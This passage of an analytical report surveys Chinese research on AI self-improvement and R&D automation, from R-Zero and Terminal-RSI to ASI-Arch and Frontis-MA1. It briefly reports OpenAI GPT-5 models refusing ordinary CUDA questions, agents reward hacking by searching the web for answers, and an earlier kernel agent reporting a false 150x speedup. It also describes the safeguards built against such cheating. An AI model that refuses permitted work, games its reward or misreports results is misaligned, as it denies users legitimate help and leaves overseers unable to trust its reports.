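| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The first round raised the average score by about 5.5 points, the next two together added one point, and in the fourth the model got worse. By the third round, about half of the official answers were wrong, according to Gemini.

Both judges can make mistakes, and probably make more on harder problems, so part of the measured decline may be judge error. The problems did get harder, at least when graded against GPT-4o's answers. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's.

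Wrong answers don't fully explain the collapse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its official answers were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half of its official answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and strengthens its existing biases. Among the sizes they compared, larger models took longer to decline, but all eventually did. Using one model for both roles made matters worse, and its score peaked after a single round.

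R-Zero belongs at level 3 of the five-level scale, because the system decides what to practise next. People designed the reward and the filter, and the system can't change either. The Challenger is part of the improver and changes from round to round, so R-Zero has a small recursive element. But R-Zero's gains shrink and then reverse, so it falls short of full recursive self-improvement.

### Terminal-RSI

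Tencent's later *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that works through a computer's command line, where it reads files, installs software, edits code and runs tests. A verifier that the agent can't alter then inspects the state of the machine and decides whether the task is complete, so the system doesn't depend on a vote. Zongxia Li and Haitao Mi had also worked on R-Zero. The base model, Qwen3.8-27B, comes from Tencent's competitor Alibaba.

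Training consists of two cycles, each with a rewriting stage and a refinement stage. In the rewriting stage, the agent first attempts tasks in several harnesses, and the system keeps only the attempts that pass the verifier. The model turns each success into a runbook, a set of instructions for doing the task again. A reviewer that sees only the public task and the runbook checks the runbook for problems such as leaked answers. The agent then follows the runbook in a fresh environment. If it passes again, the system deletes the runbook from the record and trains the model on the remaining actions, so that the model learns to do the task without the runbook.

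The refinement stage uses reinforcement learning with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. After rewriting, the actor behaves differently, so the critic's estimates are no longer reliable. Replacing the critic would waste what it had learned, so Yang and colleagues keep the actor fixed for four updates while the critic adjusts to it, then train both together.

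They also changed how the system credits actions for a success that comes much later. A standard method reduces an action's credit a little for every token, or piece of text, between the action and the result. An action followed by a long software log gets less credit than the same action followed by a short one, even though the log's length has no bearing on how good the decision was. Terminal-RSI reduces credit only when the agent takes a new turn. This makes a difference in long attempts, and 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) reports that attempts averaged between 50 and 117 turns during training.

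The reward caused a different problem. In the first cycle, an attempt earned points in proportion to the number of checks it passed, even if it failed overall. Yang and colleagues examined 4,352 attempts and found that failed ones had collected 50.1% of all the reward. In 48 cases, the agent had passed every check that ran on the scenario and still failed the task. For the second cycle they wrote a new formula:

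R = S + P/(P + D)

S is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for each family of tasks. On a task with 11 checks and a D of 10, an attempt that passes nine checks but fails overall earns 9/19, or about 0.47. One that passes all 11 and succeeds earns 1 + 11/21, or about 1.52. A failed attempt always earns less than 1, so it can never earn as much as a successful one. When Yang and colleagues rescored the same attempts with the new formula, the share of reward going to failures fell to 28.7%.

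The gains are large for a model of this size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 51.7% to 86.5%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it rose from 0% to 19.8%. The average over four versions of the benchmark rose 29.9 points, from 20.7% to 50.6%. The first rewriting stage contributed 13.6 of those points, and the three later stages contributed the rest. Very long tasks remain difficult. On one benchmark of such tasks, the agent completed 5 of 46, up from none.

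字母榜, a Chinese technology publication, calls the system a "small RSI" and lists its main limits. Yang and colleagues used only one 27B model, evaluated it three times, and did not repeat the training from other random starting points. Gains this large are unlikely to be luck, but one training run isn't enough to tell how much the result would vary between runs.

The word "recursive" in the paper's name means that the stages repeat. People assembled the 3,000 training tasks, chose the order of the stages, and decided which alternative versions to drop. They also designed the new reward, which was the most important change to the improvement procedure. Terminal-RSI is therefore self-improvement at level 1 of the scale, below the older R-Zero, even though its measured gains are much larger. Benchmark scores don't show how much of its own development a system controls.

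### Hy4 and Tencent's position on RSI

Tencent makes a broader claim about Hy4, a large open-weight model it released in preview less than two months before *Terminal-RSI*. The company says Hy4 helped to optimise its own training methods, data, evaluations and low-level operators, including GPU kernels. The model proposed approaches, ran experiments and used the resulting code and logs in later attempts. Tencent calls this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

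SentiSense's *Tencent Open‑Sources 770‑B Hy4 LLM for Coding and Announces Self‑Improvement Loop* reports that Hy4's changes to the software that runs it raised throughput, the amount of work it can process in a given time, by 31.8%. This gain is useful and fairly easy to measure, since engineers can run the same model before and after the change. It is much harder to find out whether Hy4's work on data and training methods produced a better model, because Tencent would have to train the model with and without those changes, which is very expensive at 770 billion parameters.

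If the loop works as Tencent describes, Hy4 is at level 2, because it finds and tests ways to improve parts of its own system. The measured throughput gain doesn't establish the "recursive" improvement Tencent announced, because faster software doesn't show that Hy4 has become better at finding the next improvement.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, makes much the same distinction. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* introduces him as a former OpenAI researcher. He spoke at Tsinghua University on 18 November 2026. *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that he wants models to do concrete engineering work such as producing data, checking experiments and restructuring code. He accepts that this automation brings real benefits, but says that to prove recursive self-improvement, a laboratory must also show that the gain from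 one round makes the next round more effective, and that it can keep verifying this.

Yao's team was similarly cautious three days later in a public Q&A on Reddit. Asked whether Hy4 could produce the next model on its own, the team said that the relevant abilities were at an early stage and that it had built internal benchmarks to track them. Tencent has shown Hy4 working with a system called Hyra 2.0 to improve the infrastructure for training small models, and is now developing Hyra 3.0. The people who built the model are claiming less than the phrase "recursive self-improvement loop" suggests.

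Yao also has a personal reason to be careful about small experiments. He developed ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. When he tried to train a 13-billion-parameter model on examples of this behaviour, the results were so poor that he began to doubt his judgment as a researcher, but he later concluded that the model had probably been too small. Conversely, a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so his team tests some designs at several sizes to see whether the benefit lasts. R-Zero's main experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, and Terminal-RSI's only model has 27 billion, so neither shows how its method would perform at the size of Hy4.

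Even with such tests, people make large decisions on incomplete evidence. One Tencent researcher admitted that the team had started training Hy4 after fewer data experiments than the researcher wanted, and compared the outcome to winning after betting everything. An AI that could run those experiments cheaply would be valuable to Tencent even if it never led to recursive self-improvement.

The team named reward hacking as the hardest problem in long reinforcement learning runs. Agents exploit gaps in the training environment, for example by searching the web for an answer they are supposed to work out. The team then has to repair the environment and update its lists of permitted and blocked websites, so people still do routine maintenance on the evaluator between rounds.

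Yao has also reorganised Tencent so that research of this kind is more likely to reach its products. According to 字母榜, Tencent's older AI Lab did not work closely with the team that trained the company's models. Its researchers now form the Frontier group inside the model department, and that group produced *Terminal-RSI*. 字母榜 connects the paper's rewriting stage to Hy4's data work and its refinement stage to Hy4's training methods, but says nobody yet knows whether the method works on a model as large as Hy4.

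### ByteDance's CUDA Agent

ByteDance's best-documented contribution concerns the speed of GPU kernels, the programs that each run a single operation on an AI chip. Training a large model means running the same kernels an enormous number of times, so faster kernels let the company finish each experiment sooner or run more experiments on the chips it already has. An AI that writes faster kernels therefore makes it cheaper to develop the next AI, which may write even better ones.

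The size of this effect depends on how much of the total time the kernels take. If they take a fraction f of a training run and become s times as fast, the whole run becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose the improved kernels took up half the run and became 2.11 times as fast. The run would then be about 1.36 times as fast. Even infinitely fast kernels could only double its speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

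In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips. They started from ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time.

Expert-written kernels are too scarce and expensive to serve as training examples, so Dai and colleagues built a set of problems instead. They collected standard operations from two popular code libraries and had a language model combine up to five of them into a single task. A model learns more from combined tasks than from separate ones, because a good kernel can pass data from one operation to the next without writing it to the chip's main memory. The researchers kept 6,000 tasks after removing those that gave random or constant results, ran too quickly or too slowly, or closely resembled the test problems.

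For each task, the agent measures where the existing code is slow, then writes a kernel, compiles it, tests it and revises it. It alternates between reasoning and acting, as in Yao's ReAct, for up to 150 turns during training. It is told to continue until the kernel gives correct results and runs at least 5% faster than torch.compile, the study's baseline. This compiler is part of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and speeds up code automatically.

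The evaluator gives each result one of four scores:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The kernel gives wrong output | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch only | 2 |
| More than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile | 3 |

If ordinary PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds and torch.compile takes 8, a correct kernel gets a reward of 2 if it takes 9 milliseconds, and a reward of 3 whether it takes 7 milliseconds or 1. Dai and colleagues chose these fixed steps because some operations are far easier to speed up than others, and a reward equal to the raw speed-up would favour the easy ones. When they used the raw speed-up as the reward, the agent beat torch.compile on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% under the four-step reward.

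The first training attempt collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the text such models first train on, so the base model gave extremely low probabilities to much of the code it had to write. Tiny rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model then caused huge errors in the updates. Dai and colleagues solved this by preparing the model in stages. It first practised writing kernels in one attempt, then trained on its own successful sessions as an agent. They also trained the critic on the outcomes of recorded sessions before starting the main training. The main training then ran stably for 150 steps.

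### How CUDA Agent's evaluator guards against cheating

Kernel writing has a history of false records. Dai and colleagues cite the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier system from Sakana AI. It reported one kernel as 150 times faster than the baseline, but a user on X who timed the kernel found that it was three times slower. CUDA Agent has five guards against errors of this kind:

- File permissions prevent the agent from editing the programs that test and time its kernels.
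- The system blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, so the agent can't present existing code as its own kernel.
- Each kernel must give the right output for five random inputs, which defeats a kernel that simply returns a stored answer.
- The timer waits for the chip to finish, allows for warm-up runs and averages repeated measurements.
- The agent has no web search.

Each timing job also runs alone on one of 128 Nvidia H20 chips, so other programs can't distort the measurement. These safeguards cover the obvious ways to cheat, but testing a kernel on five inputs can't prove that it is always correct. An engineer would want further tests before using it in an expensive training run.

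### CUDA Agent against the compiler

Dai and colleagues tested the agent on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernel writing. All the models in the table ran in the same agent loop.

| Model | Correct kernels | Faster than torch.compile | Average speed compared with torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 (Zhipu) | 75.6% | 19.2% | 0.57× |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 66.8% | 22.8% | 0.66× |
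| Seed1.6, the base model | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

ByteDance's model was well behind the American models on this task before training and well ahead of them afterwards. On the 50 hardest problems, CUDA Agent beat the compiler 90% of the time, compared with 52% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher success rates for the agent than its detailed results do, including 92% on the hardest problems.

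The table compares a specialist model with general-purpose models. The American models date from November 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the table can't show who writes the best kernels now. It also has no OpenAI model, because the GPT-5 models that Dai and colleagues tried refused to answer questions about CUDA. For every model, the averages leave out incorrect kernels and use the best kernel from each session.

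CUDA Agent's kernels ran on average 2.11 times as fast as those from torch.compile, a compiler that programmers can use without special effort. Large AI companies employ engineers to tune their most important kernels by hand, so this result doesn't mean that ByteDance could double the speed of its own training. The gain would probably be greatest for new or unusual operations that no engineer has had time to tune.

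CUDA Agent is at level 1 of the scale because people designed the tasks, the reward and the training stages, and the agent does not decide how to improve itself. It is better described as AI R&D automation than as self-improvement. For it to count as self-improvement, ByteDance would have to use the agent's kernels to train its next model, and that model would then have to write better kernels. Dai and colleagues measured the kernels but did not test these later steps.

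### Kuaishou, Xiaomi and Zhipu

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, uses agents to work on a live service. Zhao's introduction to the field in Huxiu says that the agents in Kuaishou's AgentX system help to propose changes, write the code and take part in A/B tests, which compare an old and a new version on real users. Such tests can catch a change that does well on a benchmark but makes the product worse. Proposing and testing changes is level 2 work. AgentX would reach level 4 only if users' reactions also led to lasting changes in the agents themselves. Zhao lists AgentX among the systems for which it is unclear whether an improved version is better at making the next improvement.

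Other companies have made statements about self-improvement without describing a particular system, so these statements can't be placed on the scale. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her as saying that there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to it. Luo was speaking to policymakers and investors, and any company has a reason to sound confident in front of them. Her forecast can be checked in the spring of 2027.

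Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), makes a stronger claim than Yao about where this research leads. Li reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) that Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. Tang expects systems that improve their own development to transform research, but warns that they would also create new risks for human oversight. This view is compatible with Yao's doubts about the evidence that such a process has begun, because Tang is describing what would happen if it did.

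## What BAAI, CUHK and other Chinese institutes and universities have built

Chinese universities and state-backed institutes have also built self-improving systems, usually with smaller models than the companies' largest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is one of the best known of these institutes, but it mainly contributes tools that others build on. It leads FlagOS, an open-source project that helps the same AI software run on chips from different manufacturers. FlagOS includes FlagGems, a library of operations for language models written in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels.

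Such a library gives people who build kernel-writing agents working code to test against. ByteDance trained CUDA Agent only for Nvidia's chips, and American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to the best of these. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark that cites FlagGems, tests whether models and agents can write efficient kernels for several hardware platforms. An agent that could do this well would be especially useful for Chinese chips, which have fewer expert-written kernels.

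BAAI researchers have also worked on agent memory. The system in *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) stores an agent's history and searches it when a question arrives. During the search, a language model repeatedly updates a summary, keeping relevant facts, adding new ones that the evidence supports and removing anything off topic. The model is instructed not to add interpretations or recommendations. The memory can therefore help an agent recall what happened, which is a limited form of self-improvement, but the model doesn't draw lessons at this step about how to work better. The system isn't recursive, because its rules for remembering stay the same.

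BAAI also holds an annual research conference in Beijing. In this field, it mostly provides infrastructure and brings researchers together, while other institutions have built the better-documented self-improving systems.

### RSI-Anything and CUHK's joint work

BAAI expects world models, which predict what will happen if an agent takes a particular action, to become a main direction in AI. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) helped to build a system centered on one, described in *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The world model reduces the number of actions that the agent has to try for real, since running a chemical reaction or a long set of software tests takes time and money.

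The system also has a policy, the part that proposes actions. Both the policy and the world model can change with experience, in a cycle of five steps:

1. The policy proposes several actions, such as four ways to repair a program.
2. The world model predicts the result of each, and the system carries out the most promising one.
3. The system records the real result beside the prediction.
4. The results can be used to train the policy. They also train the world model, but only if its predictions have become unreliable, there is enough new data, and the remaining budget covers the cost.
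5. The system compares each new component with the old one, then compares the new pair with the old pair. If the new pair fails this last test, the system keeps both old components.

The last test is necessary because two separate improvements can make the whole system worse. For example, the policy may learn to propose bolder repairs that are better on average but unlike any code the world model has seen, so the world model starts choosing the wrong ones.

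In RSI-Anything, people set the goal, the scoring, the budget and the rules for accepting a change, and these stay fixed throughout a run. It fits best at level 3 of the five-level scale because its predictions determine which experience the system collects next.

Cui and colleagues tested different parts of this cycle in different fields. For code repair, they kept a 7-billion-parameter coding model fixed, so any gain had to come from choosing better among the four repairs it proposed. They ran it three times on each of 200 programming problems.

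| How the system chose a repair | Runs that passed all the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.0% |
| Conventional checking model of similar size | 26.3% |
| World model that stays fixed | 29.2% |
| World model that learns from test results | 31.2% |

All four methods used about 3.7 rounds of testing per problem, so extra testing doesn't explain the difference. But the gains are small. The 95% confidence interval for the fixed world model's advantage over the checking model runs from 0.17 to 5.50 percentage points, so the true advantage could be close to zero. Updating the world model, which is the part that counts as self-improvement, added another two points, and Cui and colleagues give no interval for that gain.

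There is better evidence of repeated improvement in laboratory planning, where a 4-billion-parameter model writes out the steps of an experiment. Five successive versions scored 21.8%, 38.0%, 42.0%, 44.6% and 46.0% on the same 200 tasks. The last slightly beat the 45.3% scored by a reference system that combines a trained 35-billion-parameter model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About two thirds of the gain came from the first update, and each later update added less than the one before. Ordinary training often follows this pattern as it approaches a limit. If each version had been better than the last at producing its successor, the gains should have held steady or grown.

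Two of the paper's most impressive numbers need more caution. A post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, also titled *RSI-Anything* (2026), compares them with the records in the project's code repository. One comes from a search for the best conditions for a chemical reaction. After 40 experiments, RSI-Anything reached an average best yield of 96.15%, against 82.16% for Bayesian optimisation, a standard method of choosing experiments. But the system looked up each result in a table of yields that chemists had already measured. This is a fair way to compare two search methods, though it leaves out the practical difficulties of a laboratory. Each result also only extended the history that guided the next choice, which alone does not count as revising the system under Cui and colleagues' own definition.

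The other number comes from a test in which an agent ticks the right boxes on a web page. Its success rate rose from 51% to 99%, but according to the forum post, the 99% came from a rule that follows the policy's own ranking of actions, not from the world model. A control system in the paper reached 98%. On OSWorld, a much broader test of computer use, the success rate rose by 18.4% relative to the initial agent, compared with 12.3% for an earlier method. For example, an agent that had completed 40 of 100 tasks would now complete about 47.

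Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the policy and the world model improving each other over many rounds of one task, which would be the most direct test of the paper's main idea.

RSI-Anything is only partly a CUHK project. Three of its 11 authors are at the university: Wanli Ouyang, Pheng Ann Heng and Taoyong Cui, who is also at the company PhAI Labs. PhAI Labs has five of the authors, including Cui, and three of the four corresponding authors. In *PhAI Labs提出RSI-Anything，探索通用RSI新路径*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) credits the company with the release. The other authors include researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Peking universities, so CUHK's share depends heavily on the rule for dividing credit for joint papers.

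CUHK has also worked with mainland researchers on RISE, a system for training robots. *Embodied Intelligence Upgraded*, a post on a robotics forum, lists CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory, the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab and Tsinghua University among its developers. RISE's world model has two parts, one that predicts what the robot's cameras would see after an action and one that estimates how much progress the imagined result represents. The robot's policy learns from these imagined attempts, which avoids damaging equipment and resetting the scene by hand. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over earlier methods of more than 35 percentage points in sorting moving bricks, 45 in packing a backpack and 35 in closing a box. Because these tests used real robots, they are more convincing evidence for learning from a world model than RSI-Anything's chemistry result.

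Both projects involve CUHK. RSI-Anything lists no author affiliated with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is a separate university, and the Multimedia Laboratory is part of CUHK.

### ASI-Arch

A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, with a co-author at the games platform TapTap, has built ASI-Arch, a system that automates part of the design of language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it invents and tests new architectures. An architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside a model, and training then sets the model's weights.

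ASI-Arch works on linear attention. A standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, compares every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this part of the work. With linear attention, the work only doubles. The difficulty is to save this computation without losing accuracy. The system starts from DeltaNet, a linear-attention architecture that people designed, and repeats five steps:

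1. **Proposing.** A language model called the Researcher picks one of the ten best architectures so far and writes the idea and code for a new version. It also sees four other successful designs and relevant notes from a collection of about 150, which the team drew from roughly 100 research papers.
2. **Checking.** Automatic checks reject ideas that are too similar to earlier ones, as well as faulty code, such as code that lets a model see the words it should be predicting.
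3. **Training.** An Engineer module trains a small version with 20 million parameters. If the code fails, a debugging agent repairs it. The system stops runs that are less than half as fast as DeltaNet or that have suspiciously good results.
4. **Judging.** The system gives the architecture a fitness score.
5. **Recording.** An Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down what seems to have helped. The Researcher can use these notes in later rounds.

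The fitness score is

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The function σ compresses each improvement into a number between 0 and 1, which stops one extreme result from dominating. The judge is another language model that rates how original, efficient and elegant the design is. As the measured improvements grow, σ flattens them, so the judge's ratings have more influence on which designs survive. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety late in the search. Every design must still beat DeltaNet on the measured results to advance.

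To see whether the gains carried over to larger models, the team retested the survivors at two larger sizes.

| Stage | Parameters per model | Architectures tested | Architectures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | About 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 5 | No further cut |

The whole process took about 20,000 GPU hours, or a little over eight days on 100 GPUs. That is a lot for a university project but little for a company that trains large models.

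The best of the five finalists averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet. This gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times the 0.34 points that Mamba2, a strong human design, gained over DeltaNet. But "three times" is a ratio of two small numbers, and several details in the results make it less impressive:

- The five finalists' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search but only 0.29 on six new ones, so part of the gain probably came from selecting designs that suited the original tests.
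- Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in this comparison. Most of that gap comes from a single benchmark. If one benchmark can move the average by half a point, a lead of one point is not very secure.
- The finalists trained between 18% and 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used between 42% and 99% more memory. A fairer test would give DeltaNet the same training time and memory, perhaps as a somewhat larger model.

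These gains don't justify the paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which compared the work to the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The revised paper has a plainer title and more controls. The team ran the search twice more with a different language model, and the two runs progressed almost identically, although they were far shorter than the original search. With the same number of attempts, ASI-Arch produced valid designs 37.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving code. Design rules drawn from the DeltaNet variants improved three other types of model by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. These additions strengthen the evidence that the search method works, but the final gain is no larger.

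Language models also classified the source of each part of the designs. About 52% of the ideas came from the notes on human research, 38% came from the system's own experiments and 10% were original. Among the 105 successful architectures, the share from its own experiments rose to 45% and the share of original ideas fell to 7%. ASI-Arch therefore did best when it combined known techniques and learned from its own results.

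The number of successful architectures grew roughly in proportion to the number of experiments. This suggests that more computing power would yield more discoveries, but it isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement, because the rate of discovery didn't rise. The models that wrote and judged the designs did not change as the search went on. The original search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, so one of the best-known Chinese results in AI R&D automation depended on American models. Later runs used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The same group's successor system, ASI-Evolve, extends the approach from architectures to training data and learning algorithms, so it covers more of the work of building a model.

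### Absolute Zero

R-Zero decided its official answers by vote, which made them less reliable as its problems got harder. Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play system, avoids this by setting itself puzzles about short computer programs and running the programs to get the right answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*Absolute Zero*, 2025) developed it at Tsinghua, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Pennsylvania State University.

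Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing part. Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the 3, and has to predict the 9.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 9, and has to find a suitable input. Either 3 or −3 is correct, because the system checks the answer by running the program on it.
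- In induction, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The system tests its program on other examples that the model hasn't seen.

One model both writes the puzzles and solves them. Before using a new puzzle, the system runs the program to check that it works, blocks code that could damage the computer, and runs the program again to confirm that it gives the same output. The model then tries to solve the puzzle several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, its reward for writing the puzzle is

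r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, even though Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty. Absolute Zero can safely reward harder tasks than R-Zero because its answers don't come from a vote.

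The "zero" in the name refers to the self-play stage. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. The table shows their average scores before and after self-play, on tests that did not come from the models' own puzzles.

| Starting model | Coding: before | Coding: after | Mathematics: before | Mathematics: after |
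|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although the method trained the models only on programs. Some of the gain may reflect ability the models already had. The 14B coding model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one, which suggests that its starting score understated its ability. The Llama model gained much less than the Qwen models, so the method's success depends partly on the starting model.

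Zhao and colleagues report that their 7B coding model, trained with Absolute Zero, averaged 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. However, the two had different starting points. Open-Reasoner-Zero began with the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model and trained on 57,000 human-selected examples. When Absolute Zero began with that same model, it averaged about 46.8, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. That is a small deficit for a system that needed no human-selected data.

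Absolute Zero is at level 3 of the scale, like R-Zero. The Llama version occasionally produced disturbing reasoning during training, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment". When a model writes its own training tasks, no person reviews them in advance, so developers need some other way to notice when its reasoning goes wrong.

### Frontis-MA1

In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to do machine-learning engineering, which involves preparing data, building a model for a particular task and improving it through repeated tests. Tsinghua University and the company Frontis.AI led the project, with co-authors at Zhejiang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Georgia Institute of Technology.

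The project has three parts. The first is a training environment with 5,758 tasks, drawn mainly from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions and datasets. For each task, the agent writes a program, the system runs it, and a hidden evaluator scores the result. The second is a training process that trains a model on successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning. The third is a harness that lets the trained model search for better solutions for up to 12 hours per task.

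Training and search use the same four operations. "Draft" writes a first solution, "Debug" repairs a broken one, "Improve" refines one that works, and "Crossover" combines useful parts of several. Because the model is trained on the operations it later performs in the harness, it gets better results from the same search.

The chance that the harness builds on a solution depends on its score, how much it improved on its predecessor and how different its approach is. In a task on recognising whale calls, one program ranked sixth by score but first by recent improvement. Counting improvement and difference as well as score raised its chance of selection from about 10% to 17%. The harness picked it, and the next version was slightly better than the previous leader.

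The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. The score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. The team removed overlapping competitions from the training tasks.

| Model | Harness | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting model | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% |
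| Grok-4.5 (xAI) | OpenMLE-Evo | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | OpenMLE-Evo | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Codex | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Codex | 72.7% |

Training raised the medal rate by 21 points with the harness unchanged. A second model of similar size improved by 18 points. The stronger harness, OpenMLE-Evo-Max, added about 11 more points by searching more widely and using lessons from other tasks. Frontis-MA1 uses a model small enough for a university to study, and the team is releasing the weights, tasks and code.

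The comparison with OpenAI's models is less clear. With 22 competitions and three attempts at each, the three-point lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to two medals out of 66. Frontis-MA1 had a harness designed for this kind of work, while the OpenAI models used Codex, a general coding tool. In the same standard harness, Grok-4.5 and Kimi K2.6 did better than Frontis-MA1. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

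The skills transferred to some extent. On ten tasks taken from published scientific papers, the system matched or beat the published result on five before training and seven after. Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did so on all ten.

*Frontis-MA1* qualifies the word "recursive" in its title. The agent improves other machine-learning models, not itself or other language models. Its search procedure stays mostly fixed, and people designed its training. The system is therefore AI R&D automation, at level 1 of the scale, although its skills are close to those a self-improving system would need. A natural next experiment would be to include the agent's own training code among its tasks and measure whether its successor wins more medals.

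### What each kind of institution contributes

Universities supply most of the researchers and many of the methods. *Absolute Zero* has 11 authors, nine of them at universities, and *Frontis-MA1* has 24, of whom 19 list Tsinghua as an affiliation. University teams also have good reason to publish in detail and release their code, because their reputations depend on others using their work. Xu and colleagues released all 105 ASI-Arch architectures and the system that found them.

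State support is harder to measure because it takes several forms. The state funds public universities directly and also pays for institutes such as BAAI and BIGAI. BAAI's shared software benefits both companies and universities, and *Absolute Zero* has two BIGAI authors, including one of its two corresponding authors. But author lists show where people work, not who paid for the GPUs, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of this research depends on the state.

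Companies have helped the university work most by supplying models. *Absolute Zero*, *Frontis-MA1* and the code predictor in RSI-Anything all started from Alibaba's Qwen models, as did Tencent's Terminal-RSI. Training such a model from scratch would cost far more than any of these university experiments, so by releasing the weights, Alibaba has probably done more for Chinese self-improvement research than any single paper has.

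Young companies such as Frontis.AI and PhAI Labs share researchers with universities. *Frontis-MA1* has eight authors who list both Frontis.AI and Tsinghua, and *RSI-Anything* has five from PhAI Labs, four of whom also list a university. This makes it easy for ideas to move into products, but it can also make the labels "academic" and "corporate" misleading.

Large companies still have the advantage in scale. ByteDance's CUDA Agent is more than six times the size of Frontis-MA1, the largest model any of these university projects trained. Usually only a company can afford to test a method on a model as large as Hy4.

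## What US laboratories have published and what they do internally

American companies have published some of their self-improvement methods, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also released figures on how much of their own research AI does or how well it does it. Google DeepMind has published its AlphaEvolve method, and Google uses it internally. The Chinese ASI-Arch team used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, as a comparison.

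### AlphaEvolve

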